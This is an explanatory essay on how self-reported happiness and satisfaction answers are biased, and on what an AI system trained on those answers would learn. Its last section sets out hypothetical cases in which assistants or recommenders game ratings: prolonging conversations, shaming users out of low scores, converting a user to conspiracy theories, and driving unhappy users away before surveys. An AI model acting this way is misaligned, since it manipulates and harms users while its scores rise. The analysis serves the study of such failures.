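Liu and Netzer (2023), in *Happy Times*, propose using response times to learn how feelings differ among people who choose the same answer. As Kaiser and Lepinteur explain, people tend to decide faster when their feelings are far from the boundary between two answers. Someone who chooses "very happy" at once is probably well above the boundary, while someone who hesitates is probably close to it. Response times therefore provide some of the information that the answers lack, so researchers can rely less on assuming a bell curve. However, people differ in how fast they read and how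 easily they get distracted, so equally slow answers from two people may not mean the same thing.

### The gender gap and anchoring vignettes

The distortions described so far would be a problem even if all respondents used the answer scale in the same way. If they don't, one group can seem happier than another just because it gives higher ratings for the same level of happiness.

Women around the world report slightly higher life satisfaction than men, even though they have lower incomes and feel less healthy. USC Schaeffer's *Is Self-Reporting an Accurate Tool for Measuring Happiness Among Men and Women?* describes an analysis of about 46,000 people in 103 countries. On a scale from 1 to 5, women averaged 2.98 and men 2.95. That gap is the same as between people 5 percentage points apart in their country's income distribution. The gap was more than twice as large between women and men with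 similar income, health, employment, education and marital status.

Women's moods don't explain the gap in satisfaction ratings. Women were more likely than men to say they had felt pain, worry, sadness, stress and anger for much of the previous day, but also more likely to say they had smiled or laughed. Someone can have a stressful life and still be satisfied with it, so this doesn't show that women's satisfaction ratings are too high.

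To check for differences in scale use, the survey included six anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of invented people, for everyone to rate. One was a happily married 40-year-old woman with a median income, a good family life and back pain that keeps her awake. Another was a single 25-year-old man with few friends, half the median income and worries about losing his job. Women rated all six lives higher than men did, by about 0.04 points on average.

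Suppose Maria rates herself 3 and the woman with back pain 4, while Jorge rates both himself and the woman 2. Maria thinks her own life is worse than the woman's, while Jorge thinks his is just as good. If they picture the same woman, Jorge is more satisfied than Maria despite his lower number. When the researcher used comparisons like this to put everyone on one scale, the gap reversed, with women about 0.015 points below men.

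The vignette correction depends on two assumptions. The first is that people rate themselves by the same standard as the people in the vignettes. USC Schaeffer cites studies in which this generally held, but the assumption fails if people hide their own unhappiness. A woman who overstates her own satisfaction has no reason to overstate the satisfaction of a stranger with back pain, so the correction leaves her reporting bias in place.

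The second assumption is that everyone understands the vignettes in the same way. The economist Angus Deaton and others have questioned this, because readers may differ in how much they empathise with the person described and may fill in missing details from their own lives. The gender analysis tested whether people agreed on the order of the vignettes, and they did, but people can agree on the order and still understand the vignettes differently. If women imagined slightly kinder friends for each of the six people than men did, they would rate all six higher without changing the order, and the correction would wrongly treat this as a more generous use of the scale.

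The original gap was so small that even a modest error in the correction matters. If only half of the correction reflects real differences in scale use, women are still slightly happier. The vignettes are therefore a good reason to doubt that women are happier than men, but much weaker evidence that they are less happy. The Happier Lives Institute, a research group that studies how to improve wellbeing, concludes that differences in scale use are typically too small to change the direction of an effect. The gender gap may be an exception because it was so small to begin with.

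### Calibration questions

In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) avoid some of the trouble with vignettes by also asking questions that don't require empathy. In one set, people rate how dark a circle is from 0 to 100. Everybody sees the same circle, so if one person consistently gives higher numbers than another, the two probably use the scale differently. The researchers asked 18 "calibration questions", some visual and some with vignettes, in a survey of about 3,350 people on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

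Apart from random errors, each person's answers were close to a straight-line function of everyone else's, so two numbers are enough to describe how someone uses the scale. The shifter moves all their answers up or down, and the stretcher spreads them out or squeezes them together.

Here is a made-up example. The average person rates three circles 30, 50 and 70, while Peter rates them 50, 60 and 70. His answers fit the formula

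Peter's rating = 35 + 0.5 × average person's rating

When Peter rates his life satisfaction at 70, the average person in his place would also say 70, so his answer needs no correction. But when he rates his freedom from anxiety at 45, the average person in his place would say 20, so the same way of using the scale makes this answer 25 points too high.

Benjamin and colleagues found a similar pattern across demographic groups, many of which gave almost the same ratings on calibration questions that averaged near 70 but diverged on those that averaged near 55. They also found less variation in scale use near the typical life satisfaction answer than near the typical anxiety answer. This helps explain why correcting for scale use barely affected the estimated relations between life satisfaction and demographic characteristics but changed several of those for freedom from anxiety.

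When the researchers removed both random errors and differences in scale use, measured inequality changed the most. The variance of wellbeing across people fell by more than half, so a large part of the inequality in happiness that surveys show may come from people using the numbers inconsistently or in their own way.

The correction also works on questions of fact, which is one reason to trust it. People rated their height from 0 to 100 and also reported it in ordinary units, and the two answers matched better after the correction. But only about three-fifths of the variation in scale use was common to different kinds of question. A person may be stricter when rating circles than when rating their own life, and the general correction would not adjust for that. The sample also wasn't representative, so the differences in scale use may be larger or smaller across a whole country.

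The method also works better for groups than for individuals. With a realistic number of calibration questions, estimates of one person's corrected wellbeing are biased and noisy, so Benjamin and colleagues correct averages, variances and relations between variables. This is a problem for anyone who wants to correct individual ratings before training a system on them. When people answered again about seven weeks later, nearly 90% of the variation in the stretcher persisted, but only about half of the variation in the shifter did.

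Calibration questions about how dark a circle is can show how a person uses numbers, but not whether they hide their unhappiness, because those questions carry no stigma.

### When people reset the scale

Following the same people over time cancels out a lifelong habit of generous grading, but not a habit that changes.

New Zealand uses a lottery to choose among Tongans who apply to migrate. Fabian describes a study by Stillman and colleagues, who surveyed winners and losers two to five years later and asked them to place themselves on a ten-step ladder from the poorest people to the rich. The migrants had higher incomes than the applicants who had lost, but placed themselves no higher on the ladder. Yet when they thought back to their last days in Tonga, the migrants rated their position then an average of 0.75 steps lower than their current one, so they seem to have thought that they had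 moved up.

Fabian calls this scale norming, meaning that people use the numbers differently from one survey to the next. It's hard to distinguish from adaptation, in which people's satisfaction itself returns to its earlier level. Suppose a man answers 7 before he loses his sight, 4 soon afterwards and 7 again three years later. He may have become as satisfied as he was before, or he may still be less satisfied and now call a 7 what he would once have called a 5. The migrants may also have started comparing themselves with richer neighbours, which Fabian tries to keep separate from scale norming.

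Resetting can also hide improvement near the top of the scale. A woman who answers 8 may think her life could still get much better and want to save 9 and 10 for that. If her life improves for several years, she may stretch the scale and keep answering 8.

Some of the evidence that people reset their scales is weak. In the early years of the German survey, people's ratings of how satisfied they had been a year ago had a correlation of only 0.5 with their answers at the time. They may have reset their scales or misremembered. Fabian mentions that answers from the same people one day to two weeks apart have a correlation of only 0.5 to 0.7, so ordinary noise could explain most of the mismatch.

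Fabian therefore ran two surveys, of 278 and 1,050 people, designed to make poor memory an unconvincing explanation. People could say their lives were getting better while giving the same answer each year, and he interprets the results as signs of widespread scale norming. This is better evidence, but rounding to whole numbers may explain part of it. Someone who improves from 7.6 to 8.4 will answer 8 both times without changing how they use the scale.

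If resetting is common, it is mainly a problem for comparisons over time. Reported happiness could stay flat while a country gets richer because people expect more from an 8 than their parents did, which is one possible explanation of the Easterlin paradox. Comparisons of events are also at risk, because a disability or a migration may change someone's scale more than a pay rise does. Resetting could also affect comparisons between age groups. Fabian cites a study by Ubel and colleagues in which people rated their health against "perfect health", and seemed to take that to mean something between the perfect health of a 20-year-old and that of someone their own age. An 80-year-old who answers 8 may therefore be in worse health than a 40-year-old who gives the same answer.

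Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues (2024) interviewed roughly 100 people in the UK for 30 to 60 minutes each while they thought aloud about their answers. Their paper, *Evidence Against the Simple Validity of Life Satisfaction Scales*, is an early conference draft, so details may change. The interviews supported earlier evidence that the answers are meaningful. But many people never used the top of the scale, major shocks seemed to change what the numbers meant to them, and older people were more likely to rate how their life had gone than how it was going. Only the first two are differences in scale use, since the third comes from reading the question differently.

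People also rarely described their own scale as having equal steps. This is compatible with the slider results, where the average C of 0.17 indicates mild unevenness. People may also use a scale differently from how they describe it, so the interviews are better for finding possible problems than for measuring them.

### People who use only three numbers

Barrington-Leigh (2024), in *The econometrics of happiness*, found that some respondents, especially those with little education, seem to simplify a scale from 0 to 10 by using only 0, 5 and 10. Someone who would answer 8 if they used the whole scale then answers 10.

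Rounding is a worse problem than uneven steps because it can put people in the wrong order. If one person rounds an 8 up to 10 and another answers 9 without rounding, the less satisfied person has the higher score. No relabelling that keeps the numbers in order can fix that, and Kaiser and Vendrik's tests don't cover it. Kaiser and Lepinteur found no sign of such reversals in their experiments, but their participants had signed up to take surveys online and may have been more comfortable with numbers than the general public.

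Rounding can bias averages in either direction. Suppose that, using the full scale, less educated people would all answer 8 and more educated people would answer 8.3 on average. If a third of the less educated group rounds up to 10, its average rises to about 8.7, and it wrongly appears to be the more satisfied group. If everyone in that group would have answered 7 instead, that third would round down to 5, and the survey would exaggerate the gap between the groups.

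Barrington-Leigh thinks that in practice, rounding more often hides the benefits of education and income. Earlier studies had found that, among people with the same income, those with more education are only slightly more satisfied with their lives, if at all, and sometimes less satisfied. He built a statistical model that estimates both how satisfied people are and how likely they are to round. Once the model accounts for rounding, such surprising results disappear, and income matters more than standard estimates suggest.

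The model has to estimate what people would have said on the full scale, and some people with little education may simply be very satisfied. But that doesn't easily explain Dolan, Layard and Metcalfe's finding that people who rated their lives 10 were older, poorer and less educated than those who answered 9, even though ratings otherwise rose with better circumstances. A group of people who round up to 10 would produce this break in the pattern. The people in Tanzania who put themselves at the bottom of the ladder but rated their satisfaction either 0 or 10 may also have been simplifying the scale, although rounding can't explain why some chose 0 and others 10.

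Rounding is mainly a problem for comparisons between groups, but it can also affect trends. Respondents in the German survey tend to move away from the ends of the scale over the years. Barrington-Leigh suggests they may be getting used to the question and starting to use more of the numbers. If so, someone's answer could drop from 10 to 8 with no change in their satisfaction.

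## Whether satisfaction is what people want

If everyone answered honestly and used the scale in the same way, a system that raised life satisfaction scores would make people more satisfied with their lives. But people also care about their children, their work and their reputation, and they may prefer a life they would rate as less satisfying.

Researchers can test whether satisfaction is what people want by comparing what people expect to make them happy with what they choose. A stated preference is what people say they would choose, and a revealed preference is what they actually choose. Economists would ideally know what someone would choose under good conditions, which Benjamin and colleagues explain may include full information, time to think and freedom from temptation. Nobody has data on such choices, and what people click on late at night can be very different from them.

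### Choosing the less happy option

In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (2012), Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues surveyed 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a nationally representative sample of 1,000 adults by telephone, and 633 students at Cornell University. Most of them read about pairs of options and said which they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied.

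One of Benjamin and colleagues' 13 scenarios was a choice between two jobs. One job pays $80,000 a year and leaves time for about 7.5 hours of sleep a night, while the other pays $140,000 but leaves time for only about 6 hours.

On average, the two answers matched 83% of the time, so expected happiness is a good guide to what people say they would choose. But the mismatches mostly went in one direction:

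| First option or second option | Group | Happier with the first, would choose the second | The reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interesting internship or boring one that helps a career | Students | 35% | 3% |
| More sleep or more pay | Students | 23% | 1% |
| More sleep or more pay | National sample | 7% | 1% |
| College with a lively social scene or a more selective, isolated one | Students | 22% | 3% |
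| Pay cut near friends or pay rise in a strange city | Patients | 14% | 2% |
| Apple or orange | Students | 3% | 2% |

The percentages for students exclude those who expected no difference in happiness. The researchers included the fruit question as a check because little besides enjoyment is at stake, and the two answers to it nearly always matched.

The internships are the most worrying case for anyone who wants to maximise happiness. Although 62% of the students expected the interesting internship to make them happier, only 30% would choose it. If a careers assistant recommended whichever internship each student expected to make them happier, more than half of the students it sent to the interesting one would have preferred the other.

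The students also rated how each option would affect 11 other aspects of life. Their own happiness alone explained 38% of the variation in their choices, the other aspects explained 21%, and all twelve explained 41%. The aspects that explained the most beyond their own happiness were a sense of purpose, control over one's life, the family's happiness and social status. The other aspects mattered more for the internships, where own happiness explained only 24% of the variation and the other aspects added 13 percentage points.

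Some mismatches could be mistakes. When the researchers asked the students, only 7% said they had made a mistake, though 23% thought they might regret a mismatch. Weak willpower doesn't seem to be the main reason either, because the main conclusions didn't change when Benjamin and colleagues instead used people's answers about what they would want themselves to choose.

Asking both questions together may have encouraged people to give different answers, as it seems to have done with happiness and satisfaction. Some participants therefore answered only one of the two. Among them, the average gap between the share choosing an option and the share expecting to be happier with it was 7.4 percentage points, compared with 10.8 among people who answered both. So perhaps a third of the gap comes from asking the questions together.

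The choices were also hypothetical. *What Do Happiness Data Mean?* (Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues, 2021) describes a later study that avoided this problem by asking graduating medical students about the ranking of hospital training programmes they had just submitted. The students usually preferred the programme where they expected to be happiest, but prestige, career prospects and location also helped explain their rankings. The mismatch between their rankings and their expected happiness shrank only slightly when the researchers included the happiness they expected over their whole careers and in retirement, so the students weren't just giving up happiness now to have more later.

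### Money, progress and places

In all seven scenarios where one option offered more money, people favoured that option more when choosing than when predicting their happiness. This difference could distort the prices economists work out from satisfaction scores. Suppose aircraft noise lowers satisfaction by 0.3 points and an extra $10,000 a year raises it by 0.1. The noise then seems to do $30,000 of harm a year. But if money counts twice as much in people's choices as in their satisfaction, they would put up with the noise for $15,000. Hiding unhappiness after a loss causes the opposite error, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

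The gap between happiness and choice is another way to think about the Easterlin paradox. In a pilot question, Benjamin and colleagues asked students whether they would rather be born in 1950 or 1990, and which would make them happier. Most answered 1990 to both. Among the rest, choosing 1990 while expecting to be happier in 1950 was more common than the reverse. If others feel the same, average happiness could stay flat for decades while people get lives they prefer.

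Where people live provides evidence from real choices. If people could move freely and wanted only satisfaction, they would keep leaving less satisfying places until rents and wages made every place equally satisfying. But Benjamin and colleagues cite several studies that found sizeable differences in average wellbeing between parts of the US. Glaeser and colleagues suggest that survey answers reflect pleasant surroundings but not the lower spending power that people accept to live there. If so, the correlation Oswald and Wu found between satisfaction and the attractiveness of states also suggests that satisfaction leaves out something people want. However, this argument assumes that moving is easy, and many people stay in places they dislike because they want to be near their parents.

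### What people want more of

The 2012 scenarios covered only a few aspects of life. In *What Do People Want?*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025) compared 126 aspects, including life satisfaction, financial security and getting enough sleep. Their main results use more than 570,000 choices by 896 people on Mechanical Turk.

Participants first rated aspects of their own lives over the past year from 0 to 100. They then chose between small changes from those levels, for example between a rise from 58 to 62 in one aspect and a rise from 70 to 72 in another. In the researchers' model, a person chooses to improve A instead of B when

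value of a point of A × points of A > value of a point of B × points of B

If a woman values a point of her family's happiness five times as much as a point of respect for her traditions, she will choose two points of happiness over eight points of respect, because two times five is more than eight. People are not perfectly consistent, so the researchers allow for error and fit the values to all the choices, much as engineers fit a reward model.

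Respondents valued family, money and health most. A point of these was typically worth 5 to 20 times a point of the average aspect, and parents valued a point of their children's health at 67 times the average. Standard survey measures such as happiness and life satisfaction were worth only about 1.6 to 2 times the average, and signs of status ranked in the bottom tenth. In the abstract of a later version, Benjamin and colleagues call happiness and life satisfaction important but still rank family, health and financial security higher.

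The instructions in the *Web Appendix for “What Do People Want?”* (2026) told participants to assume that only one aspect of their life would change. Someone offered four more points of life satisfaction therefore had to imagine being more satisfied while her health, family and bank balance stayed the same, which is closer to a change of opinion about her life than to a better life. Her answer doesn't show that people hardly care whether they are satisfied. It is still relevant to AI, because a system that learns to raise satisfaction scores may do so more easily by changing how people see their lives than by improving their health or finances.

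The instructions may also help explain why global public goods ranked low. For public matters, such as events in the nation or the world, participants were told to consider only the effects on themselves and their loved ones. They imagined moving to one of two copies of the Earth, both of which would continue to exist whichever they chose. A low value for clean air elsewhere therefore doesn't mean that people are indifferent to strangers.

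The ranking also depends on the units. A point of children's health may represent a bigger change than a point of feeling calm. Benjamin and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using standard deviations instead of points, and reached broadly the same conclusions. They also found that preferences varied far more within demographic groups than between them, so a system could predict little about what someone wants from age and sex alone. The participants weren't representative of Americans, and the main sample contains only people willing to answer nine rounds of these questions.

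### Stated preferences are answers too

Stated preferences aren't an unbiased check on happiness scores, because they are also self-reports. A father who cares a lot about his status may not want to say so, even on a web form, and he would hesitate to rank it above his children's health.

To estimate how much this matters, Benjamin and colleagues asked participants to rate, for each aspect, whether people would understate how much they want it, so as not to look bad. More respectable aspects tended to get higher values, but respectability explained only 15% of the variation in the estimates. The later version gives a range, from estimates that take the answers at face value to ones that correct for social desirability, probably too much. Such corrections can remove real preferences, as they can with social desirability scores. For example, parents are supposed to want healthy children, and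 nearly all of them do.

The low value people placed on status in the newer survey still looks suspicious. In the 2012 survey, status was one of the four aspects that best explained students' choices after accounting for their own happiness. The researchers inferred this from choices between jobs, colleges and internships, so students didn't have to say they valued status, whereas people in the newer survey had to choose it openly over something else. Embarrassment could explain the difference, but so could the different samples and questions.

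People chose money more often than they expected it to make them happier, and social pressure probably doesn't explain this. People are probably reluctant to admit that they would take a pay rise over living near their friends, so the true gap could be larger.

### What people think the question covers

People may also answer a different question from the one researchers have in mind. Benjamin and colleagues asked each of about 3,000 Americans one of eight wellbeing questions, and then how much weight they had given to different areas of life, periods of time and groups of people. They repeated the exercise with about 1,500 others and a slightly different set of questions.

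Economists disagree about the period that answers to happiness and satisfaction questions cover. Answers to the standard happiness, life satisfaction and ladder questions were mostly about the present, but people also gave some weight to the past and a little less to the future. The answers therefore didn't neatly fit the present alone, the present and future, or a whole life. Of the questions tested, only the one about happiness yesterday came close to covering the present alone.

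The price an economist puts on a harm can depend heavily on the time span people consider when they rate their satisfaction. Suppose an economist estimates from satisfaction scores that unemployment does $60,000 of harm. Benjamin and colleagues explain that if the answers cover only the present, this is a one-time cost. If they cover a whole life, then under some simplifying assumptions it is a yearly cost, which comes to $1.2 million over 20 years.

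Researchers also disagree about whose wellbeing the answers include. People said they gave the most weight to themselves, then to their immediate family, and little or none to people outside it. So if a mother rates her satisfaction a 6 partly because her son is depressed, a system that adds up the family's scores will count part of his suffering twice.

It's unclear whether people can tell how they arrived at an answer. The Canadian adults mentioned earlier often cited the future and rarely cited past events, which doesn't fit well with these results. People may give the past some weight when a survey asks about it, even if they wouldn't have brought it up themselves. But the weights people gave to areas of life correlated with values estimated from other people's stated choices, and were higher for areas the question named, so people aren't just inventing them.

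Small changes in wording had large effects. Replacing "personal" with "family" in a question about overall wellbeing made people give far more weight to their families. Anyone who designs a training signal can therefore use wording to influence what people consider when they answer, provided they know what they want the question to cover.

### Four views of a good life

That is partly a philosophical choice. Philosophers usually distinguish three theories of wellbeing, and some add life satisfaction as a fourth. They can disagree about which internship is better for a student:

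| Theory | What makes a life go well | Question that fits it best | The better internship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | More pleasant than unpleasant experiences | How people feel from day to day | The one that leads to more enjoyment over her life |
| Desire theory | Getting what one wants | What she would choose if well informed | The one she would choose if well informed |
| Life satisfaction theory | Judging one's own life favourably | Life satisfaction | The one that leaves her more satisfied with her life |
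| Objective list | Goods such as knowledge, love and friendship | Separate questions about each good | The one that adds more of these goods, even if she doesn't value them |

If the students are right about which internship would make them happier over their whole lives, a hedonist would say many of them are choosing badly. A desire theorist could say they are choosing well, because they want a career more than enjoyment.

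Plant (2025), in *Can I get a little less life satisfaction, please?*, argues against the life satisfaction theory. He first asks why being satisfied with your life would be good for you. If it is good because it feels good, then every other pleasant feeling should count too, and the theory becomes hedonism. So its defenders have to say that satisfaction matters because each person has the authority to decide what makes their own life go well. Plant thinks this makes the theory a kind of desire theory, about desires for one's life as a whole.

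One of his objections is that the theory lets people decide how well their lives are going for any reason and at any time. Suppose a healthy, cheerful woman decides one morning to judge her life entirely by the results of her football team. According to the theory, her life would get worse whenever the team lost, even if she still enjoyed everything else as much as before.

He also objects that the theory leaves out too many beings. Babies and some animals can't judge their lives as a whole. If wellbeing consists in such judgements, nothing can be good or bad for them, not even severe pain.

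The best reply to the first objection is to count only judgements that are informed and really the person's own, as the philosopher L. W. Sumner does. A whim about football probably wouldn't qualify. This also keeps the theory's main attraction, which is that it lets people assess their lives by what they themselves consider important. Other researchers have called this democratic. Someone who uses another measure must be prepared to tell a contented person that her life is going badly. But the reply works better for considered judgements than for survey answers. In the first survey about what people have in mind, the median time to answer the wellbeing question was 12.6 seconds.

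Defenders can answer the second objection by limiting the theory to people who can judge their lives, and using feelings to assess the well-being of babies and animals. That is workable in practice, but it's strange to think that pain is bad in itself for a child until she learns to evaluate her life, and afterwards is bad only if it affects her evaluation.

Plant thinks people's answers to life satisfaction questions capture something important about how their lives are going, and he doesn't want governments to stop asking. He objects only to treating the answers as the ideal measure. He also suspects that a government trying to maximise life satisfaction might adopt different policies from one trying to maximise happiness, but says he knows of no analysis that has compared them.

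## What a learning system infers from distorted answers

Suppose a company decides satisfaction is close enough to what people want, and trains an AI system on its users' answers to satisfaction surveys. The training procedure receives only the reports, r = h + b, and adjusts the system to raise them. The damage from the bias b depends less on its size than on what it varies with.

### Everyone overstates by the same amount

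If everyone adds half a point to their answer whatever happens to them, the difference between two single outcomes stays the same, and the system ranks them correctly.

This changes when users give a rating at every step and training maximises the total. Over n steps, the reported total is the true total plus n × b, so a positive b is a bonus for every extra step. Suppose users rate each exchange with an assistant on a scale where 0 means it made no difference to them, and they add half a point out of politeness. The first four exchanges solve their problem and are worth 2 points each. After that, every exchange wastes their time and is worth −0.3, but they report 0.2:

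| Length of chat | True total | Reported total |
|---|---|---|
| 4 exchanges | 8 | 10 |
| 14 exchanges | 5 | 12 |

Training on the reports will teach the assistant to keep people talking.

Researchers know this problem from training agents in simulated tasks. *Reward Learning with Trees* explains that positive rewards at each step encourage an agent to prolong a task, while negative ones encourage it to end the task. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests, includes a tiny environment in which the agent can go back and forth between two states or stop early. In experiments from *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), agents that received only positive rewards failed to learn the task and always continued until time ran out. In an environment with several ways to end the task, negative rewards made attempts shorter but less successful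 than neutral rewards did.

A satisfaction scale from 0 to 10 causes the same problem even if everyone is honest, because every answer above 0 adds to the total. Engineers can subtract a baseline so that a worthless exchange scores 0, but they need to know b to choose the right baseline. Asking for a single rating at the end of each conversation also helps, but the problem returns if the company adds up the ratings from all of a user's conversations in a year.

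Comparisons between outputs don't reveal the constant either. In the usual method, which Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) describe in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, people compare two stretches of behaviour of equal length. Any constant adds the same amount to both, so it doesn't affect the predicted choices, and the fitted reward model could contain any constant. In their analysis, the damage from errors in the fitted model depends on how much total reward an agent can get from a loop, a stretch of behaviour that ends where it began. If that total is positive, the agent can always get more reward by repeating the loop.

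### Some people hide more than others

Suppose a company offers free counselling to the user who reports the lowest satisfaction. Ana's true wellbeing is 2, but she moves her answer a third of the way towards 8 and reports 4. Ben's is 3 and he reports 3, so he gets the counselling even though Ana is worse off.

Shading also makes improvements look smaller, so a system that instead offered counselling to the person whose score would rise the most could still choose the wrong person. If counselling would raise Ana from 2 to 5, her report would rise only from 4 to 6. If it would raise Ben from 3 to 5.5, his report would rise by the full 2.5 points. The system would choose Ben, although Ana would benefit more.

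The mistake can also affect people who have never answered a survey. If one group hides unhappiness more than another, a reward model that can identify members of the first group will underestimate how much help they need and how much they benefit from it.

### The bias depends on what happened

A bias that varies with the outcome can make a harmful option look like the better one. In machine learning, a policy is a rule for how a system acts in each situation. Suppose a company tests two policies for an assistant and asks users how happy they are from 1 to 7. Policy B damages people's relationships, and they overstate their happiness by 0.57 after this kind of harm, the average that Andreoni and colleagues found for an imagined breakup:

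| Policy | True wellbeing h | Bias b | Report r |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.20 | 0 | 4.20 |
| B | 3.90 | 0.57 | 4.47 |

The system picks B, which leaves people 0.30 points worse off. It makes this kind of mistake whenever the difference in bias is larger than the difference in wellbeing:

b(B) − b(A) > h(A) − h(B)

Collecting more answers makes the mistake more certain. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 1.5 and 100 people try each policy, A will come out ahead by chance about 10% of the time. With 1,000 people per policy, that almost never happens.

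The example is extreme because B harms every user. Suppose instead that B leads one user in ten into a breakup that lowers their wellbeing by 2 points, but also raises every user's wellbeing by 0.17 points. B then lowers average wellbeing by 0.03. But the people who broke up report the breakup as a loss of only 1.43 points, so the average report rises by about 0.03 and the system still wrongly chooses B. When only one user in ten overstates their happiness, though, the bias adds just 0.057 to the average, so it can only reverse the ranking of policies whose true averages differ by less than that.

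### Unhappy people don't answer

Reports can also mislead when everyone who answers is honest. Suppose 80 of an app's 100 users would rate their satisfaction 7 and the other 20 would rate it 3. The average is 6.2. If half of the unhappy users don't answer, it becomes

(80 × 7 + 10 × 3) / 90 ≈ 6.56

The average has risen, but nobody is more satisfied than before. To raise it by the same amount by helping users, the company would have to raise the scores of roughly nine unhappy users from 3 to 7. If the other ten unhappy users also stop answering, the average rises to 7. Training on the average therefore rewards anything that makes unhappy people close the app before the survey appears.

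Missing answers also distort trade-offs. A change might raise the satisfaction of each of the 20 unhappy users by 1 point and lower that of each of the 80 happy users by 0.2. Across all 100 users, it adds 20 points and takes away 16, so it is worth making. But only 10 of the 90 users who answer are unhappy, so among them the change adds 10 points and takes away 16, and the system learns to avoid it.

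The company can at least count the missing answers. If the scale runs from 0 to 10, the ten silent users could have given any score, so the true average is between 5.9 and 6.9. To narrow that range, the company has to assume something about how the silent users feel. If it assumes they feel like the unhappy users who did answer, it gets 6.2, which is right in this case.

### The system can change the answers

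The bias can change as the system learns. An assistant might tell people, just before they rate a session, that users with a positive attitude get the most out of it. A low rating then seems like an admission of a bad attitude. Suppose the remark lowers how people feel, h, by 0.1 points but raises the bias, b, by 0.5, so reports go up by 0.4. If better advice would raise h by only 0.2 and leave b unchanged, training will favour the remark, even if nobody intended it.

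Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study systems like this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, a person has a "cognitive state" at each step, which includes any beliefs and emotions that affect how they rate the system. The system's actions can change this state. The system influences a person if their state develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing.

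In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and would rate the first one a recommender system shows him at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at 100. By the third step the later ratings have made up for the first, so a system that maximises the sum of his ratings will convert him.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple settings with two states, where the change from one to the other can't be reversed. If the average rating after influence can be higher than the best average without it, then a system that maximises the total rating will favour influence, provided it plans far enough ahead. Suppose users who are embarrassed to complain keep reporting 6.5, while the best honest service gets 6.2. Over enough conversations, the system gets a higher total by creating the embarrassment, even if doing so brings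 a few bad ratings at first.

Training the system to maximize only the next rating rules out slow forms of influence, but not those that work at once. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets an immediate click but gradually destroys the user's trust. A system that optimizes only one step ahead always chooses clickbait, while a longer horizon would take the loss of trust into account. The remark about positive attitudes also works immediately, so a short horizon wouldn't prevent it.

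Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for such a system and find problems with all of them. If the system serves the preferences a person had at the start, it may keep those preferences from changing. For example, a therapy chatbot may encourage unhealthy thoughts that a user would otherwise have come to question. If it serves the preferences people end up with, it is free to change them. They consider standard RLHF similar because people judge outputs after seeing them. A stricter rule allows only policies that every possible version of the person would consider at least as good as having no system. In Bob's case, the only policy that meets this rule is to do nothing.

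Bob's conversion differs from embarrassment because he sincerely likes the recommendations afterwards. The same is true of Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant learns that soothing her health worries gets better ratings than encouraging her to eat well, and she ends up truly satisfied with her unhealthy diet. Her reports contain no bias at that point, so even a perfect method for removing b wouldn't reveal a problem. Whether the assistant helped her depends on whether her earlier wishes still count.

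### Why more answers can't separate h from b

Even when the system has no influence, reports alone can't show how much of r is true wellbeing. The proof takes one line. Choose any function g of a person's situation x, add it to h and subtract it from b:

[h(x) + g(x)] + [b(x) − g(x)] = h(x) + b(x) = r(x)

Suppose a report r is the sum of true wellbeing h and bias b. Adding any quantity g to h and subtracting it from b leaves r the same in every situation, so no number of reports can favour the original pair over the new one. Random slips don't help, because they are added to r either way. If g = b, the new bias is zero and everyone is honest. If g = −2h, the new wellbeing is −h, so the people who seemed happiest are the most miserable and the bias conceals it.

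For the two policies above, at least three explanations fit the reports equally well:

| Explanation | h and b under A | h and b under B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 4.20 and 0 | 4.47 and 0 | B |
| Users of B hide some harm | 4.20 and 0 | 4.20 and 0.27 | Neither |
| Users of B hide more harm | 4.20 and 0 | 3.90 and 0.57 | A |

A learning system can't tell from the reports alone whether a difference in answers comes from how happy or satisfied people are or from how they report it. The studies of reporting bias all add an assumption to separate the two. Randomly assigning survey modes works if the mode doesn't change people's lives, and asking people whether they would misreport works if they answer that question honestly.

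Looking at what people do instead of what they report doesn't avoid the problem. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide a person into a goal and a "planner" that turns the goal into actions, sensibly or not. They prove that for any behaviour and any goal, some planner would produce that behaviour from that goal. A man who eats cake every night may love cake and be good at getting what he wants, want to lose weight but have no willpower, or hate cake and always do the opposite of what he wants.

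The last explanation is absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations, as scientists often do to rule out absurd ones, isn't enough here. Reversing both the goal and the planner gives an explanation that is about as simple and predicts the same behaviour. Some of the simplest explanations are useless, such as one in which the person has no goals and just does what they do. A realistic explanation is complicated because it has to include many particular biases.

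Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that the realistic account is far from the simplest isn't a full proof, because it depends on which programming language you use to measure simplicity and on how complicated human irrationality is. But the conclusion applies easily to surveys. The simplest explanation there is that b is zero for everybody, so a system that favours simple explanations would treat every report as accurate. They conclude that engineers have to supply "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is acting against their own interests.

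*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a system could learn more by intervening. It models a user who repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the results. Suppose half of the meals at a restaurant are good, but the user also remembers 40% of the bad ones as good. Meals will seem good to the user 70% of the time, so the user will behave exactly like an unbiased person at a restaurant where 70% of meals are good. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only the choices can't tell these two users apart any better than by guessing at random, however long they watch.

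They also model confirmation bias, in which people ignore bad results more as they become more confident in an option. An observer can detect this by making the option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user will give up on it, while a biased user who is already confident enough will keep choosing it. The test may not work for a bias that doesn't change with confidence. For example, a user who sometimes overlooks good meals but never mistakes a bad one for good will react to a run of bad meals just as an unbiased user would.

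The observer in this model knows much less than a real company, which can see more than choices and can ask questions. The model also assumes that the user learns in one specific way. To apply the test to wellbeing, a company would have to make its users' lives worse on purpose.

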